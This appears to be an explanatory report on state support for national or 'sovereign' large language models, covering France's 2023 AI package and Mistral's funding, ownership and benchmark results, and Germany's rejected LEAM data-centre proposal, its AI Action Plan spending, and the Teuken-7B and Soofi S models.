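# Government competition to build national large language models: France, Germany and China since 2023

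## What is a national language model, and how can a government bring one about?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and code. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such models. In 2023 public authorities in France, Germany and China announced money, computing power and policy support for large language models developed at home, and dozens of other governments have since done something similar. Officials and journalists tend to call the results "national" or "sovereign" models. They use both words loosely, for models that a public institute trained on a public machine as well as models that a private company built for its own shareholders with a minister's approval.

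### How developers make a model

Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard form. The model is then pre-trained. It predicts the next fragment of text, and software compares the prediction with the real text and makes small corrections to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. For leading models, pre-training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. The next stage, post-training, needs less computing but a lot of human labour, because people write example answers, rate the model's outputs and set tasks with checkable solutions. Finally, the developers add a chat window, filters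 and other software, and release the product.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Analysts compare the computing capacity of data centres and countries in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in the world at a given date.

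In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected training figures from developers' own reports. Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million chip-hours to train on 4,096 Nvidia H200s. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek thus trained a model nearly ten times larger on about the same quantity of text in less than half the chip-hours. Much of the saving came from using only 37 billion of the model's parameters for any one fragment of text and doing the arithmetic at lower precision. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million, but Lu and colleagues warn that such figures often cover only the final run and leave out the failed experiments before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from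 scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Chips are the hardest input to get. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes electric power as the usual bottleneck in 2024 and 2025 and chip production as the bottleneck in 2026. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and a new factory takes two to four years to build, so a government cannot fix the shortage quickly by spending more. Location matters too. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, by the Carnegie Endowment's count (2026).

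A national model also needs engineers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the full cost of developing several leading models of the time, computing hardware for 47 to 64 percent and energy for only 2 to 6 percent. Few people have run a large training job, and experience matters. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The model also needs text, which is plentiful in English but much scarcer in small languages. Singapore's team had to write its own tests for Lao and Khmer because no good ones existed.

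A much cheaper route is to take a model that someone else has published and train it further on local text. One of Singapore's SEA-LION models, built on Google's Gemma, needed eight chips and 1,350 chip-hours for this. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that most government-backed model projects that disclose their starting point have built on an existing model. A "national" model may therefore well be an American or Chinese one with further training on local text. About 40 percent of model projects start from scratch, and all of those lag far behind the frontier.

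### What ChatGPT changed for governments

Many states had AI strategies before 2022. ChatGPT then gave the public a working product, but OpenAI kept the model behind it private. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), companies and research teams elsewhere tried to repeat the result but ran short of computing power and data, so states funded infrastructure. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes how governments that had mostly regulated digital technology became participants in the market for it. They also kept regulating, and the European Union was then negotiating its AI Act. The Act's legal term for a model that can do many different tasks is "general-purpose AI model", though in 2023 most people said "foundation model".

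CNAS counts one government-backed project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026, in 67 countries outside the United States and China. The number did rise, but the count overstates the increase because it begins in 2023 and omits earlier projects. For example, Bloom, an open multilingual model, had already been trained on the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer.

### Owned, funded or favoured

A state owns a model when a public body trains it, holds the parameters and decides who may use them. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon models come close to this, since a state-backed research institute develops them. Singapore's SEA-LION is another case, run by a national programme on a government budget of about $52 million.

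A government can also fund a model without building it. South Korea's science ministry gave grants for A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters that appeared in December 2025. A consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom built it, and SK Telecom bought the chips itself, according to the project entry in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The ministry controls such a model only as far as the terms of the grant allow.

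A state can also simply favour a private company's model. The company belongs to its shareholders and decides what to sell, while the government helps with money, contracts or political support. Such a company is usually called a national champion. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany are examples. Both governments supported the companies' fundraising in 2023, as Chavez notes, and Canada's government did the same for Cohere.

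Lu and colleagues use a broader definition. They count a government as "building" a model even when a private firm does the work, provided the government has enough leverage over the firm to put national objectives first. In November 2025, France and Germany agreed to use Mistral's models and the software of the German company SAP in public administration. Lu and colleagues list this partnership both as a case of building and as a hybrid, where it is a way of buying a service. The broad definition may do no harm to an official choosing a supplier, but it is a poor guide to who is competing with whom, because it can count a customer as a builder. It also obscures what a government can do in a dispute. A ministry can order its own institute to withhold a model or to keep a loss-making one running, but with a national champion it can only persuade, threaten to stop buying, or legislate.

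### Why "proprietary" misleads

The owner of a proprietary model keeps its parameters private and sells access to it. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the parameters and run it. ("Open source" should also include the training data and code, but the developers of most models with that label publish only the parameters.) Both states and private owners can release models either way.

Most governments that want a language model of their own have made it open rather than proprietary. Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) classifies 43 of 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China as open. Six of the 43 had only announced a release, which leaves 37, and 11 of those attach conditions such as a ban on commercial use. Only three projects were clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam. Governments favor openness because a free model spreads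 the language and culture in its training text more widely than a paid one, and because it gives local firms a substitute if a foreign supplier withdraws.

Private companies, among them Mistral, Meta and China's Alibaba, also publish weights, but they decide this for each release and may keep the next model closed. Meta, for example, judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form after internal safety tests. Once others have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

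### The tools

Public supercomputers are the most visible tool. The state buys a machine and gives developers time on it. Italy did this with Leonardo, which a developer used to train the Italian-language model Modello Italia. Computing projects make up 59 percent of the 184 projects on CNAS's list, compared with 32 percent for models and 9 percent for data. A government can also pay for researchers' time on machines it doesn't own. The United States does this through the National AI Research Resource, which has $30 million for fiscal year 2026. CNAS estimates that private companies are investing roughly $23,000 in AI for each of those dollars, so a subsidy of this size helps universities but has little effect on the development of the most advanced models.

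Research grants pay for a defined piece of work and do not change who owns the company. In an equity investment, a public bank buys shares alongside private investors. The company does not have to repay the money and can spend it as it judges best. The state gets a stake, sometimes with a say in how the company is run, and risks losing its money.

Governments can also share training data, by opening archives or paying for new collections. The training data for Sweden's GPT-SW3 models included text from a free online library of Swedish literature. The source of the text may affect a model's answers. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, tested a model for traditional Chinese that, when asked about National Day, gave the date of China's, 1 October. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to make things up, while Chavez thinks training text from China probably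 made such errors worse.

Procurement supports a company by creating demand for its product. A government acts as an anchor customer when it commits to buying the product so that the company can grow, and this commitment may also help the company raise private money. Governments often keep the details of such contracts secret, so the public record probably understates how much they use procurement.

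The last tool is licensing, which requires a developer to get permission or meet set conditions before releasing a model. It costs the state little and produces no model by itself, but it determines which models reach the public. Chinese law requires chatbots to follow "core socialist" values. Such rules can also protect domestic firms, and China's earlier internet controls drove out Google and shut out Facebook and Twitter.

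### What "sovereign AI" means

Sovereign AI has no agreed definition, but the most useful one is a state's ability to develop or run AI without depending on a foreign supplier that could cut it off. Nvidia, itself a supplier, did much to spread the term. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI, and sovereign AI customers reportedly now bring in about $30 billion of Nvidia's revenue (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*). Older disputes about the internet also influenced the idea. For China, digital sovereignty has meant the state's authority over information. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) interprets the European idea as wider, including the choices open to society as a whole.

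The strictest meaning of "national" is ownership. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. No country has full control if that includes minerals and chip factories. Tanner and colleagues call full self-sufficiency infeasible for almost any state and recommend managing dependence through alliances. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, which all gain if states keep buying abroad. However, CNAS reaches the same conclusion, even for the United States.

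Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, tried to put the matter into a formula. They write a country's control over its models as

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C}

Here x is spending on models and a is the country's skill at turning money into capacity. D and C are its capacities in data and computing, each between 0 and 1, and θ is the strength of the link between them. Because D and C are multiplied, neither adds anything without the other. The paper concludes that a country weak in either will struggle to control its models. That conclusion is more believable than the formula, in which a large enough x brings M close to 1 even when C is zero, as though a country could buy its own model without any computers.

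In a looser sense, a model is national if it runs inside the country. This keeps data under local law, at least on paper, and many "sovereign cloud" products offer it. But a data centre can be domestic by its address, its owner's nationality or the origin of its chips, and Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) points out that these tests give different answers. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the computing projects that CNAS tracks. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will go to court to fight any order to suspend service, which implies that such an order is possible.

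In the third meaning, a state may depend on foreign suppliers as long as it can choose them and switch between them. Stanford HAI favours this version, and an episode in June 2026 shows its appeal. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. The order was an export control, a government limit on selling chips, software or access to models abroad. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer that day. Access returned on 1 July. Customers could have carried on if they had a second supplier beyond the reach of US export controls or ran downloaded weights on their own machines.

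Downloaded weights become outdated, however, because commercial developers replace their models within months to about a year. A state that wants the improvements must go back to the original developer or learn to make them itself. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) argues for this reason that open weights alone may not give an organisation enough control, because it still depends on whoever trained the model.

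## What did France announce in 2023, and what came of it?

On 14 June 2023 President Emmanuel Macron promised €500 million to "create champions" in AI at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. The founders of several French start-ups appeared with him, AFP reported in *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023). One of them was Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI. The company was four weeks old and had no product, according to Vanham and Gordon (2023) in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, but it had raised €105 million that week. The €500 million was for universities rather than for private companies to build a national language model, and Mistral raised most of its money from sources other than the French state.

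### What the package paid for

The French government published the details two days later in *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent* (2023). The €500 million was for research and teaching at five to ten universities and schools, which the government called AI clusters. It wanted to place at least three French institutions in the world's top 50 for AI and to double the number of highly trained specialists. The government did not instruct the clusters to build language models, though they might well train people who would later do so.

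The other sums were much smaller. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, was to run a €40 million call for "digital commons", mainly training and test data that anyone could use. Applicants could also ask for money to publish a trained model or adapt one to a particular profession. Another €25 million would pay for advice and training for small and medium-sized firms. The state would enlarge Jean Zay, its research supercomputer, within months, and a far more powerful machine would follow in 2025. Macron also promised an international contest between general-purpose AI models, with details to come within weeks. In May 2024 the French Ministry of Culture still listed that contest among the schemes yet to be set up.

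On the day of the speech, Bpifrance (2023) separately announced that it was setting aside €50 million for seed investment in generative AI, which means buying shares in newly founded companies. Of the sums announced that week, this one came closest to funding companies like Mistral, although Bpifrance had already invested in Mistral by then.

Much of the money was not new. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, traces the clusters to November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. That month the government announced the second phase of its AI strategy, with €1.5 billion of public funds. Language models had no real place in it, and a research programme designed in late 2021 did not treat generative AI as a priority, even though its planners had consulted scientists widely. After ChatGPT, officials concluded that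 France depended almost completely on foreign technology for generative AI, and they cut or stopped other schemes to make room for it. Even so, it received €136 million, or 13 percent of the second phase's budget, while about two-thirds went to higher education and research.

### Bloom and the Jean Zay supercomputer

The government had a precedent in Bloom, an open model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 languages. BigScience, an international collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face, designed it, and by the government's account researchers trained it on the Jean Zay supercomputer between May 2021 and May 2022. BigScience published the weights in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared. The state supplied the computer but did not own the model, and the researchers decided what to train and on what terms to release it. Bloom was about as large as the leading American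 models of 2020, but it was a research model with no popular chatbot built on it, and few people outside the field noticed it.

The 2023 package again offered public machines and open data for others to use. The state kept its promise best with the Jean Zay supercomputer. The Cour des comptes reports that its capacity rose from 37 to 126 petaflop/s (one petaflop/s is a million billion operations per second). The funding included €40 million from the strategy and €5 million from GENCI, the public body for national supercomputers. Technicians extended the machine without shutting it down, and its waste heat can now warm the equivalent of 1,500 homes.

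Researchers and companies asked for more than five times the computing time available on the enlarged machine. The state had set aside €10 million for engineers to help users, but had paid only €1.3 million of it by mid-2025, and the delay made the team hard to manage. The auditors reported in November 2025 that the larger machine promised for that year, now called Alice Recoque, was still in preparation, with construction targeted for the end of 2026.

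### What the state delivered

The table compares the announcements of June 2023 with the auditors' figures two years later.

| Measure | Announced, June 2023 | Budget in 2025 | Paid by 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University clusters | €500 million | €360 million | €61 million |
| Open data and models | €40 million | €58 million | €9 million |
| Enlarging Jean Zay | no sum given | €40 million | €40 million |
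| Advice for small firms | €25 million | €10 million | about €7 million |

The last payment figure is the auditors' total minus the amounts under their other headings. The auditors also give the clusters' original budget as €450 million rather than €500 million, but the cut was at least a fifth on either figure. The government also shortened the clusters' contracts from seven years to five.

An international jury picked nine AI clusters, and the French Ministry of Culture published the list in May 2024. The largest grants went to Université Paris Sciences et Lettres (€75 million), Université Grenoble Alpes (€70 million) and a partnership between Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC (€70 million). The state made its first firm commitments only in November 2024, three years after announcing the scheme. Companies showed more interest than expected and contributed well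 over the required minimum of 20 percent. They include the American company Meta and the Chinese company Huawei. The clusters are meant to train 101,600 people a year in 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. However, the grants mostly cover temporary jobs, and the auditors doubted that universities could build lasting courses on that basis.

The government budgeted €1,055 million for the whole second phase, about a third less than it had announced in 2021. By mid-2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. Payments were low partly because a five-year research grant is paid out over five years, but the late start was a bigger reason. The call for open data and models opened in June 2023, and the first commitments followed in June 2024, after several generations of language models had been released and superseded.

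The Cour des comptes nevertheless called the turn to generative AI a success. France had one company working on generative models at the start of 2023 and about ten soon afterwards, and several rankings put it first in Europe. The auditors credit the open-data call with helping to attract investors and with encouraging some developers to publish their models, especially for images. They also credit the national AI coordinator, who met many founders before they had set up their companies or decided to do so in France. Both effects are plausible, and the coordinator's meetings cost almost nothing. But the auditors also complain that the government never properly evaluated either phase of the strategy, so nobody has measured what the companies would have done without it. Official claims of success could also be generous. In May 2024 the French Ministry of Culture included two of Meta's models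 when it listed three of the world's most powerful models as "trained or developed in France".

The auditors were much harsher about the state as a buyer, finding that it had made very little use of procurement to bring AI into public services. The government's digital directorate preferred to develop its own tools, and its first assistant for public service desks gave poor answers and could not reliably trace its sources. Valentin, a right-wing deputy in the National Assembly, said in a July 2026 written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, that the post of national AI coordinator had also stood empty from July 2025 to March 2026.

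### Who paid for Mistral, and who owns it

Mistral's three founders came from American companies, Mensch from Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta. The American fund Lightspeed led their €105 million first round. Bpifrance also invested, but did not say how much in its announcement. Two other American funds led the next rounds, Andreessen Horowitz in December 2023 and General Catalyst in June 2024.

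In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion funding round for Mistral. Nvidia, Bpifrance and the American funds also took part, and the deal valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Laurence, in *Mistral AI lève 3 milliards d'euros (et accueille Samsung à son capital)*, puts the company's total fundraising up to the summer of 2026 at about €2.7 billion.

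Mistral then more than doubled that total in one deal. Landauro and Howcroft (2026), in *Mistral valorisé à environ €21 mds après une levée de fonds*, report a €3 billion round on 8 September 2026, at a valuation of about €21 billion. Samsung led it with the American investor PSG and the Scaleup Europe fund, which the European Commission launched. Microsoft did not take part. According to Benin Web TV's *Mistral AI : 3 milliards d'euros levés, valorisation au-dessus de 21 milliards* (2026), Bpifrance bought more shares and the state of Luxembourg became a shareholder.

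Mistral is therefore a private company with some public shareholders. Its finance director told AFP in September 2026 that the founders still controlled it, according to Alliancy's *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour garder de l'élan*. Valentin objected that the main investors in France's champion of sovereignty are not European, which was a fair description of the early rounds but less so after ASML invested. Mistral's reliance on Nvidia chips to train its models exposes it to a cut-off more than foreign shareholders without control do.

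### Data centres and Microsoft

Since 2025 Mistral has put much of its money into buildings and chips. In February 2026 it committed €1.2 billion to data centres in Sweden. In March it borrowed $830 million from banks including Bpifrance and HSBC for a data centre near Paris with more than 13,000 Nvidia chips, according to the Observer. By September it had put €4 billion into data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe. *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets out Mistral's plan for up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. The company is asking large customers to commit jointly to several years of computing, so that it can build more than any one of them could pay for.

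Microsoft has made two deals with Mistral. In February 2024 it invested €15 million and began selling the new Mistral Large model through its Azure cloud. The second deal, announced on 21 July 2026, is worth several billion dollars. Microsoft helps pay for Mistral's European data centres, and Microsoft's customers can use those centres as well as two more Mistral models on Azure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented the deal as a way to give Europeans assured access to technology from both continents. An industry analyst told the Observer that Microsoft also wanted a third supplier to gain bargaining power with OpenAI and Anthropic, on which it relies heavily. Mistral, which markets itself as a way to avoid dependence on American technology firms, now depends on Microsoft as a major customer and source of finance.

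Mistral's revenue has also grown. Mensch put the annual rate at more than $400 million at the start of 2026, and by September the finance director thought the company was on course for €1 billion. He described it as a mix of Anthropic and Palantir, an American company that adapts data software for governments and large firms. Laurence notes that some observers see this broader business as a retreat from the race for the best models, but Mistral denies this.

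### Open and closed models

Mistral first became known for models with open weights. Its first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 under a licence that let anyone use it commercially, and Mixtral followed on the same terms that December. Mistral Large, the model in the first Microsoft deal, was proprietary. Mistral published the weights of its successor in July 2024, but allowed only research use without a paid licence. Medium 3, in 2025, was proprietary again. Large 3, released at the end of 2025, had open weights again. It has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them at a time. Medium 3.5, one of the models in the second Microsoft deal, also has open weights.

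The company has moved back and forth, and no public authority appears to have had a say in it. In August 2026 it began to host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral's customers can now buy "sovereign" AI that consists of a Chinese model on American chips in a European data centre. This protects them quite well against a cut-off, but it does little to advance the goal of Europe being able to make such models itself.

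### How good is Mistral Large 4?

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips and launched a preview in October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses around 50 billion at a time. The company sold access first and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026) reported Mistral's claim that the model would be the strongest open-weight model outside China.

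The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Mistral's Large 4 a score of 38 on its general index, the best for any model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese open models did better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The best of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is about the same size as Large 4 and scored 46. It also cost $0.13 per test task, against $1.13 for Large 4 at its normal price. One of Z.ai's models scored 42 with about a third of the parameters. This is probably the most worrying result for Mistral, because a lack of computing power cannot easily explain losing to a much smaller model.

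The gap with American models is wider. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reports a score of 53 on the same index for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Large 4 was level with another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, but Large 4's list price was 8 to 14 times higher. On a test of working in a computer's command line, it scored 23 percent against Astra's 60 percent. On a test of legal work, it beat the American and Chinese models in the comparison, with 16 percent against 5 for Astra and 13 for the best Chinese model. Journal du Net also ran four tasks of its own and preferred Large 4's French prose to that of GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3, but found it weaker at coding and analysis.

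Mistral gave most prominence to a cybersecurity test on which Large 4 scored 82 percent, and called this the highest result of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0 and 1 percent, but both declined some of the tasks, so their scores are a poor guide to their ability. Large 4 scored 51 and 16 percent on the two other tests in the same cybersecurity index, leaving it behind Xiaomi's model overall.

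The French technology site Frandroid estimates that Large 4 is 8 to 10.5 months behind closed American models, according to Head Topics' *Mistral AI : Le retard sur l'IA américaine confirmé*. It based this on when one of those models first reached Large 4's score on Frandroid's own scale. Mensch puts the delay at "a few months". Frandroid's scale mixes its own tests with an overall score, so the decimal place means little, but about eight months fits the other results. The delay also grows between Mistral's releases. American companies set a new record on that scale nine times in 2026, while Mistral released one large model.

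### How much did public money matter?

Most of the June 2023 package came too late to have caused Mistral's rise. The company had raised its first €105 million before Macron announced the package. It had released two well-known open models and sold a proprietary one through Microsoft before the state committed any money for open data and models. The clusters came later, and their graduates cannot have trained Mistral Large 3.

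Bpifrance invested in Mistral early enough to have made a difference, but the entire first round, of which it supplied only part, was equal to less than 2 percent of the roughly €5.7 billion that Mistral has raised since. A public bank's backing can reassure other investors, and at the beginning this may have helped more than the money. But American funds were competing to back former Google and Meta researchers in 2023, and Mistral, which had no product, could raise money only on its founders' reputations. Public computing helped a little. When Mistral released its first model, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, the European supercomputer in Italy, and CoreWeave, an American company that rents out chips.

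The French state probably helped Mistral more through decades of spending on mathematics and engineering than through anything Macron announced at VivaTech. All three founders studied at elite public institutions in France, and Google and Meta had both opened research laboratories in Paris, partly because they could hire such people there. The benefit to Mistral is hard to quantify, and the same spending also supplied its American competitors with staff.

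Public bodies matter more to Mistral now than at the start. In 2026 Bpifrance lent it money, and a fund launched by the European Commission helped lead its largest funding round. The French government, which the auditors had criticised for buying so little, has made a non-exclusive agreement with Mistral for an AI assistant for civil servants. The US government may have helped even more. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic gave European companies a reason to want a local supplier, and Mistral closed its deal with Microsoft and its €3 billion round within three months of the order.

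## What did Germany announce in 2023, and what came of it?

Germany had a detailed proposal for training large language models five months before Macron spoke at VivaTech. In January 2023 the KI Bundesverband, an association of about 400 German AI companies, published a feasibility study for a national AI data centre under the name LEAM (Large European AI Models). The federal economy ministry had commissioned the study. The government considered the proposal for a year, then rejected it. Meanwhile, the research ministry announced €1.6 billion for AI but set none of it aside for such a centre. Publicly funded German consortia have since trained two fairly small models, and Aleph Alpha, the country's best-known private developer, has agreed to merge into a Canadian company.

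### The data centre that Germany did not build

For its study *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland*, the KI Bundesverband compared 125 large models published since 2017. American developers made 73 percent of them and Chinese developers 15 percent. Companies made 86 percent, and universities and research institutes made most of the rest. The only German model in the study's charts was Luminous, from Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

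The association thought that Germany was short of experts, data and computing power, and it focused on computing power. German research institutes had strong supercomputers, but scientists shared them and had to apply for time. A team that planned well could train a copy of a known model this way, but it couldn't try many new designs one after another, as the American companies did. The association estimated that training large models would fully occupy Germany's most powerful computing centres for almost two years.

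The association therefore proposed a separate machine with 4,480 Nvidia A100 chips, which could train a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in a week to a week and a half. It budgeted €379.5 million over four years, including €260 million for hardware, €77 million for electricity and €36 million for 60 staff. The electricity figure is about €27 million too high on the association's own assumptions, because it is the price of running at full power around the clock, while the association expected the machine to draw 65 percent of its maximum power on average. A new building would have taken up to three years, so the association advised renting space from an existing operator and recommended Norway, Sweden, Finland and Iceland for their cheaper cooling.

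The evidence of demand was weaker than the engineering. More than 80 percent of the experts surveyed wanted Germany to build an AI ecosystem and models based on European values, according to silicon.eu's *AI Language Models*. But the association had launched LEAM itself in 2021 and sent its questionnaire mainly to its own members, few of whom replied. About a third of the 71 firms that answered neither used large models nor planned to. When asked what would change their minds, 58 percent of these firms mentioned lower costs, and equal shares mentioned open models and available data. Only 38 percent mentioned a lack of computing power, and 25 percent a lack of European models.

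The association also interviewed AI managers at large companies such as BMW, Siemens and SAP. These companies wanted to adapt existing large models with confidential data rather than develop their own, but they could not do so while the best models ran only on their owners' computers abroad. This is a good argument for open models but a weaker one for German models, because Mistral, Meta and Alibaba have since published weights that a German company can run on its own machines, without any German data centre for training.

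The federal government first answered questions about LEAM in March 2023, in *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*. It found the association's earlier estimate of €300 million plausible, but promised nothing and was still examining the technical and legal options. It did not agree that a lack of computing power put Germany's digital sovereignty in acute danger, and pointed to four AI service centres that would receive €55 million up to 2025 to give researchers and smaller firms access to suitable machines.

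In its final answer, in February 2024, the federal government told parliament that the proposal had turned out to be unsuitable, without explaining why, and that the budget contained no money for it. Money was probably a large part of the reason, because three months earlier the Federal Constitutional Court had struck down €60 billion of planned borrowing, and every ministry was looking for savings. But the government also conceded that companies in Germany had too little capacity for training large models, which was the association's main point.

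### What the €1.6 billion covered

The research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, presented a summary of her AI Action Plan on 23 August 2023 and published the full version on 7 November. Her ministry, the BMBF, was already running 50 AI programmes and promised at least 20 more. It planned to invest more than €1.6 billion in AI during the parliamentary term, which had begun in late 2021.

The only figures behind this total were the ministry's yearly AI budgets, which rose from €17 million in 2017 to €280 million in 2022, with €427 million planned for 2023 and €483 million for 2024. The last three years add up to about €1.2 billion, so the opposition Christian Democrats asked about the other €400 million. In its reply, *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), the Bundesregierung said the €1.6 billion combined money the ministry had already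 spent, money committed to current projects, and provisional lines in the 2024 draft budget, including permission to sign contracts that would fall due in later years. All of it was subject to available funds.

Part of the steep rise came from a change in how the ministry counted. Up to 2022 it reported only the extra money from the government's 2018 AI strategy. For the Action Plan it added other projects with a clear link to AI, and the government admitted that the earlier and later figures were only partly comparable. The Christian Democrats also thought the minister was promising 150 additional AI professorships, but universities had already created all 150 with the ministry's support. Macron's university clusters had a similar history.

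Stark-Watzinger's ministry, the BMBF, aimed to make Germany one of the leading developers of generative AI and wanted a significant share of large models to come from Germany and Europe. Its measures included grants for efficient machine learning, models for climate and energy research, and easier access to public supercomputers, among them JUPITER, a new machine in Jülich that was due to start at the end of 2024. The ministry saw little promise in imitating the American or Chinese approach and preferred to combine AI with German strengths such as manufacturing. This may have been a sensible use of a limited budget, but the measures were too modest to match the aim of leading in large models.

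The KI Bundesverband (2023) complained the next day that the ministry had still not divided the €1.6 billion among its programmes, ten weeks after first announcing the sum. It suspected that the total included projects with only a loose connection to AI. It was most disappointed with the plans for computing, because the ministry relied on existing supercomputing centres, gave no firm sums for expanding them, and planned no large data centre where companies could train and run models. The ministry also did not explain how start-ups would get through the slow procedures for booking time at these centres.

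The association's complaint was justified, although it was defending its own proposal. Under EU state aid rules, companies can use publicly run computers only for early-stage work that does not yet compete in the market (The Decoder, *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong research but few models*, 2026). A bigger public supercomputer therefore does little for a company that wants to train and sell a model.

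In February 2024 the German government finally gave a spending breakdown, but it covered all ministries together, not the Action Plan specifically. The row for other spending is the total minus the amounts the government could assign to a purpose.

| Purpose | Spent in 2022 and 2023 | Committed for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | €730 million | €336 million |
| Start-ups and smaller firms | €209 million | €53 million |
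| Infrastructure | €182 million | €61 million |
| Professorships | €28 million | €26 million |
| Other or mixed purposes | €391 million | €360 million |
| Total | €1,540 million | €836 million |

Almost half of the €1.54 billion went to research grants. Infrastructure received about €91 million a year, while LEAM alone would have cost about €95 million a year. To pay for LEAM, the government would have had to double its spending on AI infrastructure or drop all the other infrastructure it funded. The government also spent slowly, as France did. By October 2023 it had spent €1.57 billion of the €3.5 billion set aside for its AI strategy from 2018 to 2025, and had committed another €1.25 billion.

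### Teuken-7B and Soofi S

Germany's public funding for language models came from the economy ministry, outside the Action Plan. The first project, OpenGPT-X, began in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and ran for three years. Its eleven partners included two institutes of the Fraunhofer research organisation, the research centre in Jülich, the broadcaster WDR and Aleph Alpha. They wanted the models to answer questions from media audiences, process insurance claims and assist drivers. In early 2023 they were training a first model with 12 billion parameters.

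In November 2024 the partners published Teuken-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It covers all 24 official EU languages, and about half of its training text was not in English, which made it useful for research on languages that American developers tend to neglect. It came late as a product, because Mistral had published a model of the same size 14 months earlier and German companies could download much larger ones by the end of 2024. The project had eleven partners, a three-year grant, a shared supercomputer and goals set in 2021, so it was probably never going to keep pace with a start-up.

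The next project, SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), is in effect a much smaller LEAM. The KI Bundesverband coordinates it, and one of the project's spokesmen, Jörg Bienert, was the association's president when it published the LEAM study. The economy ministry contributes about €20 million, roughly a twentieth of LEAM's cost, partly from EU funds. The partners set out to train a model with about 100 billion parameters. By June 2026 they had announced Soofi S, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them to process each fragment of text.

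They trained it between 24 March and 13 May 2026 on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips, for about 253,000 chip-hours in all, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi*. That is less than a tenth of the chip-hours that DeepSeek-V3 took, though the chips were newer and faster. Training compute gives a fairer comparison. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active parameters by the fragments of text and then by six:

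6 × 3 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

The same rule gives nearly seven times as much for DeepSeek-V3, which appeared in December 2024.

The chips were in a Munich data centre that Deutsche Telekom had opened in February 2026 in partnership with Nvidia. A private company had built the kind of commercial AI data centre that the association had wanted the state to pay for. The partners also saved time by using the published design of an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Nano. They trained Soofi S's parameters themselves instead of giving an American model further training on German text. But its design, chips and training software all come from Nvidia. Fraunhofer IIS defines sovereignty as the ability to use AI without permanent dependence on any one supplier from outside Europe. Soofi S largely meets this standard for users, who can run it on their own machines. Its makers would find it harder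 to train the next model without Nvidia, although they are also working on their own designs.

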